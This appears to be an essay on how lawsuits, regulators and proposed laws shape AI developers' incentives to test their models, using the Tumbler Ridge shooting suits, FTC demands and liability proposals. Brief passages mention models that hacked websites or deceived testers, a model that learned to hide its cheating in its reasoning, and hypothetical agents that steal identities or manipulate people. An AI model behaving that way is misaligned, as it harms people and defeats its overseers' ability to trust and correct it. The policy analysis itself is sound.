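According to lawsuits described in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026), OpenAI's automated system flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and attack planning" about eight months before the shooting. The plaintiffs allege that a safety team recommended telling the police, but that company leaders vetoed this in June 2025 and deactivated the account. She then opened another. OpenAI has admitted banning the account, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not reporting it. The company denies the plaintiffs'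 claim that its head of global affairs was involved in the decision.

OpenAI faced 37 claims by early September, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia then filed its own lawsuit, arguing that one phone call to the police could have prevented the attack. The province had asked for the shooter's conversations and OpenAI had refused, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026). No court has yet tested any of these allegations. OpenAI wants the victims' cases heard in British Columbia, where it says the witnesses and records are, according to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026).

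Without the flag and the staff review, the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs would have a much harder case. In its defense against a claim over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The flag and the review make it harder for OpenAI to argue that it could not have known in the Tumbler Ridge case.

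The second argument might still succeed, although American law does not usually require a company to warn people about somebody else's crime. California has made an exception since 1976 for therapists whose patients threaten an identifiable victim, and the plaintiffs could argue that a company whose staff review dangerous conversations is in a similar position. But ChatGPT is not a therapist, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the flagged messages named a target.

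A developer worried about such claims could monitor less, though a claimant might then call it careless for failing to look. It could also report many more users to the police. If software flagged one in 100,000 of 800 million weekly users (an invented rate), the police would receive 8,000 names a week, and nearly all of those people would never attack anyone. Amazon created the same problem when it reported every loose match in its training data.

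OpenAI seems to have moved towards reporting more. Later in February it told the Canadian government that it had changed its rules for contacting the police and would now refer the account it had banned. The first of the American lawsuits came in April, so public anger and pressure from Canadian ministers probably explain the change better than litigation does.

### Demands from the FTC and the states

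In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they measure, test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. The FTC's 2026 inquiry is more threatening because it can lead to a lawsuit.

On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each. The demands cover documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The agency acted after several incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in testing. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives (Curi 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety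 probe*).

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices. Like New Mexico in its case against Meta, it would prove deception by comparing a company's public statements with its internal records. This is probably why it wants both marketing materials and incident documents. An embarrassing test result is a much greater legal risk for a company that has advertised its model as safe.

That October the Trump administration also announced that AI companies must notify the government immediately of incidents. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, also co-chairs the task force that announced the rule, so a company may assume that whatever it reports will reach the agency investigating it. American aviation regulators did the opposite, letting NASA collect pilots' reports instead of collecting them themselves.

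State attorneys general have also begun to use companies' own disclosures. Eight states sued OpenAI on the day of the FTC's demands, mainly for making unfounded claims about safety. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the complaints cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The states also accuse the company of testing too little before each release. OpenAI could therefore reduce some of its legal risk by testing more and some by disclosing less of what it finds.

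Iowa's complaint includes a separate claim over how OpenAI tested autonomous agents. If a model attacks a real website during a test, the test itself harms someone. Liability for that harm gives developers a reason to contain their tests properly, but it could also discourage them from running realistic tests.

### What Anthropic told investors

In October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the document a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. In it, Anthropic tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The company also warns that the FTC investigation could be expensive and force it to change its models.

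Securities law gives a company's directors and underwriters an unusually direct reason to investigate it. Under the Securities Act of 1933, the company is liable to share buyers if the filing contains a material misstatement or omission, even an innocent one. Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by proving they made a reasonable investigation. An underwriter therefore benefits from asking to see safety tests, whereas in many of the earlier examples a company was safer without them.

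But the investigation only has to cover what would matter to an investor. A chatbot that made a million users slightly lonelier would barely affect its developer's share price unless those users sued or stopped using it. Lawsuits can change what matters to investors. After Meta's $18 billion settlement, a careful underwriter would ask about harm to teenagers, which it might once have treated as a public relations problem.

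Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic says little in the filing about the risks to everyone else, and calls for a second prospectus to cover them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. A general warning that AI could be catastrophic is also easy for Anthropic to give, since it contains no test result that anyone could compare with later events.

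### Whether developers are testing or publishing less

No published study isolates the effect of liability on how AI developers test their models. Such a study would be hard to design because the *Garcia* ruling, the European code and SB 53 came within eight months of each other, models were changing quickly during that time, and most of the largest developers faced the same laws.

The public reports would not settle the question either, because SB 53 lets developers redact them. A company that omits an awkward result may cite a trade secret or security risk, and an outside reader has little way to tell whether it also feared lawsuits.

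Developers publish some unflattering findings about their own models. In March 2025, OpenAI reported that penalising a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning had taught it to hide its intentions while it continued to cheat.

That finding carried little legal risk, because it involved no injured person who could sue, and OpenAI published it before the Raines went to court. Its publication is therefore weak evidence of how a company behaves when claimants are waiting for its results. A study showing that a chatbot worsened depression in teenagers would be far more useful to claimants.

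OpenAI's distress figures are therefore the stronger evidence against a chilling effect, since the company published them while the Raines were suing it. The lawsuit may even have encouraged OpenAI to publish them, because it could present a safer model in the same announcement. But the figures describe users' condition, not ChatGPT's effect on it. OpenAI could measure that effect by randomly giving some users the safer version earlier than others and comparing how they fared. However, that experiment could give claimants most of the evidence they need, as could one on like counts.

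## Proposals to protect testing or to penalise not testing

Suppose engineers at a chatbot company suspect that their model starts to endorse users' delusions in conversations that last for weeks. A proper test would cost money and delay a release. Legal scholars and legislators have proposed several rules that would affect whether the company runs that test, keeps the result and shares it.

### Strict liability and near misses

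Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants courts to treat developing frontier AI like blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he argues that developers should pay for the harm they cause even if they followed best practice, because best practice may not be good enough. He thinks courts ask questions that are too narrow in negligence cases. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk of driving an SUV. He expects courts likewise to ask whether a developer ran the usual tests, not whether it should have released the model at all.

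Under strict liability, a chatbot company has to pay for every user it harms, even if it was careful, so it has a good reason to find out about users' delusions and fix the problem. But users must still prove that the chatbot caused their illness. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that strict liability can give companies a stronger incentive than negligence does to avoid creating evidence of causation. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can log how people use it. If it publishes the model's weights instead, the victims of a cyberattack may never be able to show which model the attacker used. Negligence could offset the advantage of leaving no evidence, because a jury might find the riskier release careless, but strict liability has no such offset.

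Weil helped design a narrower rule, Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, which the agent does by stealing people's identities. Under the bill, the victims could hold the developer liable by showing that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a person had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. The victims would not need to prove what the developer knew, so its test records would be less dangerous to keep, although they could still lead to punitive damages.

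In June 2025, while the bill was in a state Senate committee, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier criticised it in AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025). He argues that judges and state officials lack the expertise to set rules for a technology that experts do not yet fully understand. Weil replies that this is a reason to prefer liability, because liability makes developers use their own expertise. That is a good answer for harms that victims can trace to a developer, but a weak one for harms they cannot trace.

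Weil's second proposal is for harms too large for any company to pay for. When an AI system causes a small injury in a way that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages for the larger risk. His example is an AI system that manipulates people into joining a dangerous drug trial. Suppose a company and its insurers can pay at most $10 billion (an invented figure). If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, courts could charge developers for a harm of up to $10 trillion by spreading the damages across the near misses. With only ten near misses, the limit would be $100 billion. Weil accepts that the method fails if near misses are rare, and says that governments might then need to approve models before release.

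This proposal could discourage testing, because a court would have to estimate how bad the catastrophe might have been, and the developer's own evaluations would often be the best evidence. A developer that had measured its model's skill at manipulation would have given the court grounds for a larger award. Weil also discusses requiring developers to carry liability insurance, which would encourage testing because insurers have reason to ask for evaluations before setting a premium. But van der Merwe and colleagues warn that insurers may be unable to cover such uncertain and extreme risks.

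### Negligence, with testing as part of reasonable care

Ramakrishnan would keep negligence as the main rule and thinks Weil underestimates it. In 2014 Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. A jury could similarly find that releasing a model was careless in itself. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers say instead that they took reasonable precautions, and a company that expects to make that argument needs to have run some tests. OpenAI's answer to the Raine family's lawsuit, for example, cites its testing on users' mental health.

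Reasonable care does not necessarily require the most revealing tests. Van der Merwe and colleagues, who include Ramakrishnan, suggest that it could include evaluating models for misuse and for harmful behaviour that nobody requested. They also suggest that legislatures could keep fear of lawsuits from discouraging such tests by requiring them, counting them as evidence of care, or switching to strict liability for certain risks. If testing counted as evidence of care, the chatbot company would get some credit for studying long conversations, though it would probably lose most of that credit if it found a problem and did nothing.

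Weil objects that a claimant must prove that the missing test would have prevented her injury. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement. When a maker fails to warn of a danger, for example, some courts presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. In a 1998 case, a federal appeals court allowed a finding of causation because the defendant's carelessness had raised the risk of the kind of accident that followed. But the breast-implant case *Valentine v. Baxter* supports Weil's objection, so a developer can't be sure which approach a judge will take.

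Ramakrishnan also thinks negligence works better than strict liability when a disaster would bankrupt the developer. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets can choose between three safety programmes, and a catastrophe would cause $200 billion of damage. The last two columns of the table follow from his figures.

| Safety programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Society's expected cost |
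|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2,010 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1,050 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic programme. Under negligence, if courts accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, a developer that adopts it pays $50 million and owes no damages, so it prefers the advanced programme to the basic one, which costs it $60 million. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence also encourages the comprehensive programme. But by his own figures, a purely self-interested developer would still choose the basic programme if courts demanded the comprehensive one, because complying would cost $200 million rather than $60 million.

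He suggests several laws that could strengthen the incentive to investigate. A developer that loses a lawsuit might owe extra damages if it had failed to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired competent independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, its directors might be personally liable for not having hired such evaluators.

Extra damages would have to be very large, because only developers that lose in court would pay them. In the earlier manufacturer example, where the fix is imperfect and victims win one claim in five, testing becomes worthwhile only if the extra damages exceed 125, on top of ordinary damages of 100. If victims win one claim in 20, the extra damages must exceed 800. Ramakrishnan doubts that such changes would be enough. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, but he now wants a legal duty to investigate risks,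 with independent parties given the power to check the work.

### Writing everything down

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers document their tests, unexpected capabilities and safety decisions throughout development. One of its models is aviation software, whose makers must keep records that let regulators trace and audit their work. The paper also warns of "strategic overlooking", citing Japan's nuclear industry, which followed formal procedures before the 2011 Fukushima disaster while avoiding uncomfortable knowledge about safety.

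They argue that voluntary standards already carry some legal weight in the United States. In 1932, a court found a tugboat's owner at fault for not fitting a working radio receiver, even though most tugs did not have one. A court could similarly hold a developer to guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which recommends having a plan to halt development of a model that poses unacceptable risks.

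If the chatbot company had to record every safety concern, its engineers' suspicion would at least be on record. Whether anyone then ran the test would depend on who read that record. Frazier warns that rules like these can lead to "accountability theatre", in which companies produce paperwork without making anything safer. Kierans and colleagues share this worry. They want both templates that show how a company responded to a danger and independent safety boards with the power to stop development.

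They also claim that documentation lowers the legal risk of responsible developers, citing research in which judges, lawyers and insurers discussed nuclear operators. That is plausible for a company with a good record, but documentation may raise the legal risk of a company that expects to find a serious problem. The lawyers who told cybersecurity investigators not to write reports evidently thought it could.

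Kierans and colleagues would therefore offer certified developers a cap on liability, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what the American nuclear industry pays after an accident. A cap limits how much an incriminating record can cost a developer, but it also removes the financial reason to study any harm above the cap. Weil argues that the nuclear model makes sense only if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims, not to prevent catastrophes. He adds that engineers know how to make reactors safe, but nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI safe.

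### Immunity in exchange for disclosure

In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act), which is unrelated to New York's RAISE Act. The bill would make developers immune from civil claims over errors by AI products that licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use in serving clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a description of the model's training data, evaluation methods, performance and limitations, along with the instructions that shape the model's behaviour. The immunity would not cover reckless or wilful misconduct.

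The bill would encourage companies to disclose known failures more than to look for new ones. Suppose psychologists use the chatbot with their patients. If the company tests long conversations and discovers a new and material failure, it has 30 days to update its documents. It can then keep its immunity without fixing the problem. If the company never tests, it has nothing to update. It would lose its immunity only if a court considered its inaction reckless, or if its published description was less rigorous than those of its peers. The second condition gives it a reason to run any test that competitors report, but not one that nobody else has tried.

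This bargain would hurt patients, because they could sue the psychologist but usually not the developer. Lummis answers in the press release *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that the bill "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI" and gives professionals the information they need to choose their tools. That information helps only with failures the developer has found. The bill was still with the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview*, and will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

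California considered a similar exchange but abandoned it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes an early version in which the attorney general would have approved private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have been a defence to claims for injury and property damage, except those alleging intentional misconduct. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier. According to the committee's analysis, immunity removes a reason to be careful and leaves victims to bear losses they did not cause. The state's chamber of commerce and its association of consumer lawyers opposed the bill.

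That version would have encouraged the chatbot company to share its results with a certifier before release, since certifiers had to plan for developers to disclose the risks they detected. After certification, the company could have been discouraged from sharing new results, because the defence applied only if the model was certified when the injury happened, and a newly discovered failure could have led to the loss of the certificate. Van der Merwe and colleagues make the related objection that any conditional shield gives companies little reason to go beyond its conditions, so safety practice may stop developing. A certifier could update its tests every year, but it would still be choosing which harms developers looked for.

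CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that legislators first weakened the defence to a presumption of reasonable care that claimants could rebut. They later removed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final bill on 9 September 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations". Developers don't have to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit that follows the state's standards will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

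A clean audit will therefore help a developer in court, but a bad one may help the claimant. The law does not make audits confidential, so the chatbot company might commission one that covers risks it has already dealt with and leaves out long conversations. The verification organisations must report to the state each year on their methods, but not on what they found in each model. The new law may still encourage testing indirectly, because once accredited auditors routinely test for a danger, a developer that skips the test will look careless.

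Dean Ball argues in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, that the tort system is the wrong tool for most of these problems. He compares it to a casino, with large awards for a lucky few, and says judges expanded it over decades without a vote by legislators. He considers two compromises, in which developers would get protection from lawsuits either by accepting a central regulator or by meeting industry standards. His more original idea is for AI systems to negotiate a contract between the developer and each business customer that sets out who pays for which harms. In return, developers would be shielded from tort claims, and they would have to publish basic information about training, reliability and evaluations.

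A hospital negotiating such a contract would want to know how often the model made dangerous mistakes, and could refuse to buy without an answer. That would give the developer a reason to test and to share the results with customers, perhaps a better reason than fear of a distant lawsuit. But a reader of Ball's essay objected that contracts don't settle what a careless developer owes to an injured third party. Ball would let contracts include compensation for third parties, though neither side has much reason to offer them generous terms. He also concedes that his system would not suit catastrophic risks, and thinks liability alone does little to make managers prepare for them.

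### The bill Anthropic circulated

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web (October 2026), evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

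Without a licensing requirement for evaluators, a developer could more easily choose a lenient one. But in such a young field, a licence might keep out small groups with new methods. If only evidence of imminent catastrophe could block a model's release, a developer would have less to fear from a moderately worrying result and so less reason to avoid the test, but the result would also be less likely to change anything. If Anthropic's rewritten override displaced negligence claims as well as state testing laws, developers would lose one of their reasons to look for harms short of a catastrophe.

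### Protecting outside testers

Outside researchers could also test the chatbot by holding long conversations with it while pretending to be delusional. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues point out that developers' terms of service often forbid this kind of work. Midjourney, for example, banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator could reproduce film stills.

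Longpre and colleagues ask developers to commit not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. They also ask developers not to suspend these researchers' accounts, with independent reviewers helping to decide who qualifies. The proposal would protect only those who follow the disclosure rules, and universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers in advance, which addresses a worry developers may have that criminals would pose as researchers. The commitments would not solve the problem of testing whether a model can produce child abuse images, because a developer's promise cannot protect anyone from criminal law.

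Outside testing gives a developer less reason to stay ignorant of a problem, because someone else may find it first and publish it. It also gives the developer notice of the danger, which later claimants can use. To avoid notice, a company might make its reporting address hard to find or leave messages unread, as Cox did with copyright complaints. Outsiders can show that a chatbot endorses a delusion in a test conversation, but they can't count how many real users have had such conversations or compare what happened to those users afterwards.

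### Privilege and confidential reports

Legislators could instead let developers withhold evaluation results from claimants. In the manufacturer example, this privilege made testing worthwhile in some additional cases, but not where victims rarely won even without it. The American experience with environmental audits was similar.

How much the privilege harms victims depends on which tests it covers. If the chatbot company would never have studied long conversations without it, a user who can't see the study is no worse off. But a broad privilege would also cover the many evaluations developers already run for their own reasons, which would take evidence away from claimants without producing new tests. A better version would cover only tests that go beyond what the law and ordinary industry practice require. Like the privilege for lenders' discrimination tests, it could also lapse if the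 company did not act on a bad result. Claimants would still get conversation logs, and a company that advertised its good results would have to hand over the bad ones.

A developer might be more willing to report a problem to an agency that cannot punish it. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models but does not fine companies, could receive such reports, as NASA does from pilots. The new American rule on AI incidents does not separate reporting from enforcement in this way.

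Anonymity would be harder to arrange than in aviation. NASA can hide a pilot's identity by removing the name, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so a detailed report would often reveal which one sent it. The agency might have to keep the details secret until the developer fixed the problem, and users would not be warned in the meantime.

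American nuclear operators accept a similar arrangement. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose reports on individual plants stay confidential but affect what operators pay for insurance. Unlike AI developers, nuclear operators also share the cost of a major accident at any plant under the Price-Anderson system, so each has a financial reason to want the others inspected properly.

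### Presumptions against developers that did not test

A court could also penalise companies for not testing by making presumptions against them. Ramakrishnan proposes a mild form of this for AI models that clearly malfunction, for instance by encouraging a user to commit suicide. The claimant could then take her case to a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless. He thinks this matters partly because many experts who might testify for her have worked for the leading developers or depend on them for access to models. A developer could use good test results in its defence, while one without any would have less to show the jury. But the presumption covers only carelessness, so the claimant would still have to prove that the chatbot caused the death.

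A stronger rule would presume that a missing test would have revealed the danger. That would solve the problem in *Valentine v. Baxter*, much as the EU's new presumptions help claimants when a product is too complex for ordinary proof. Developers would object that a claimant can always think of a test afterwards that might have caught her injury. A legislature could respond by limiting the presumption to tests that at least one comparable developer already runs. Ramakrishnan suggests something similar for catastrophic harms, with penalties for omitting a precaution that a comparable developer used. But this limit would exclude any test that the whole industry had avoided, and it might lead developers to discourage one another from inventing new ones.

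The presumption could instead apply whenever a company's staff raised a concern and managers refused to investigate. This would cover the chatbot company if its engineers had written down their suspicion. But they might soon learn not to put such concerns in writing, as General Motors' employees did.

A warning from outside the company would be harder to suppress. If researchers sent the company transcripts in which its chatbot had endorsed delusions, the law could give it, for example, 90 days to investigate and record what it found. If it failed to do so, a court would presume that a test would have confirmed the danger. For this to work, researchers would need protection when they tested the model, and the company would have to acknowledge their reports so that it could not later deny receiving them.
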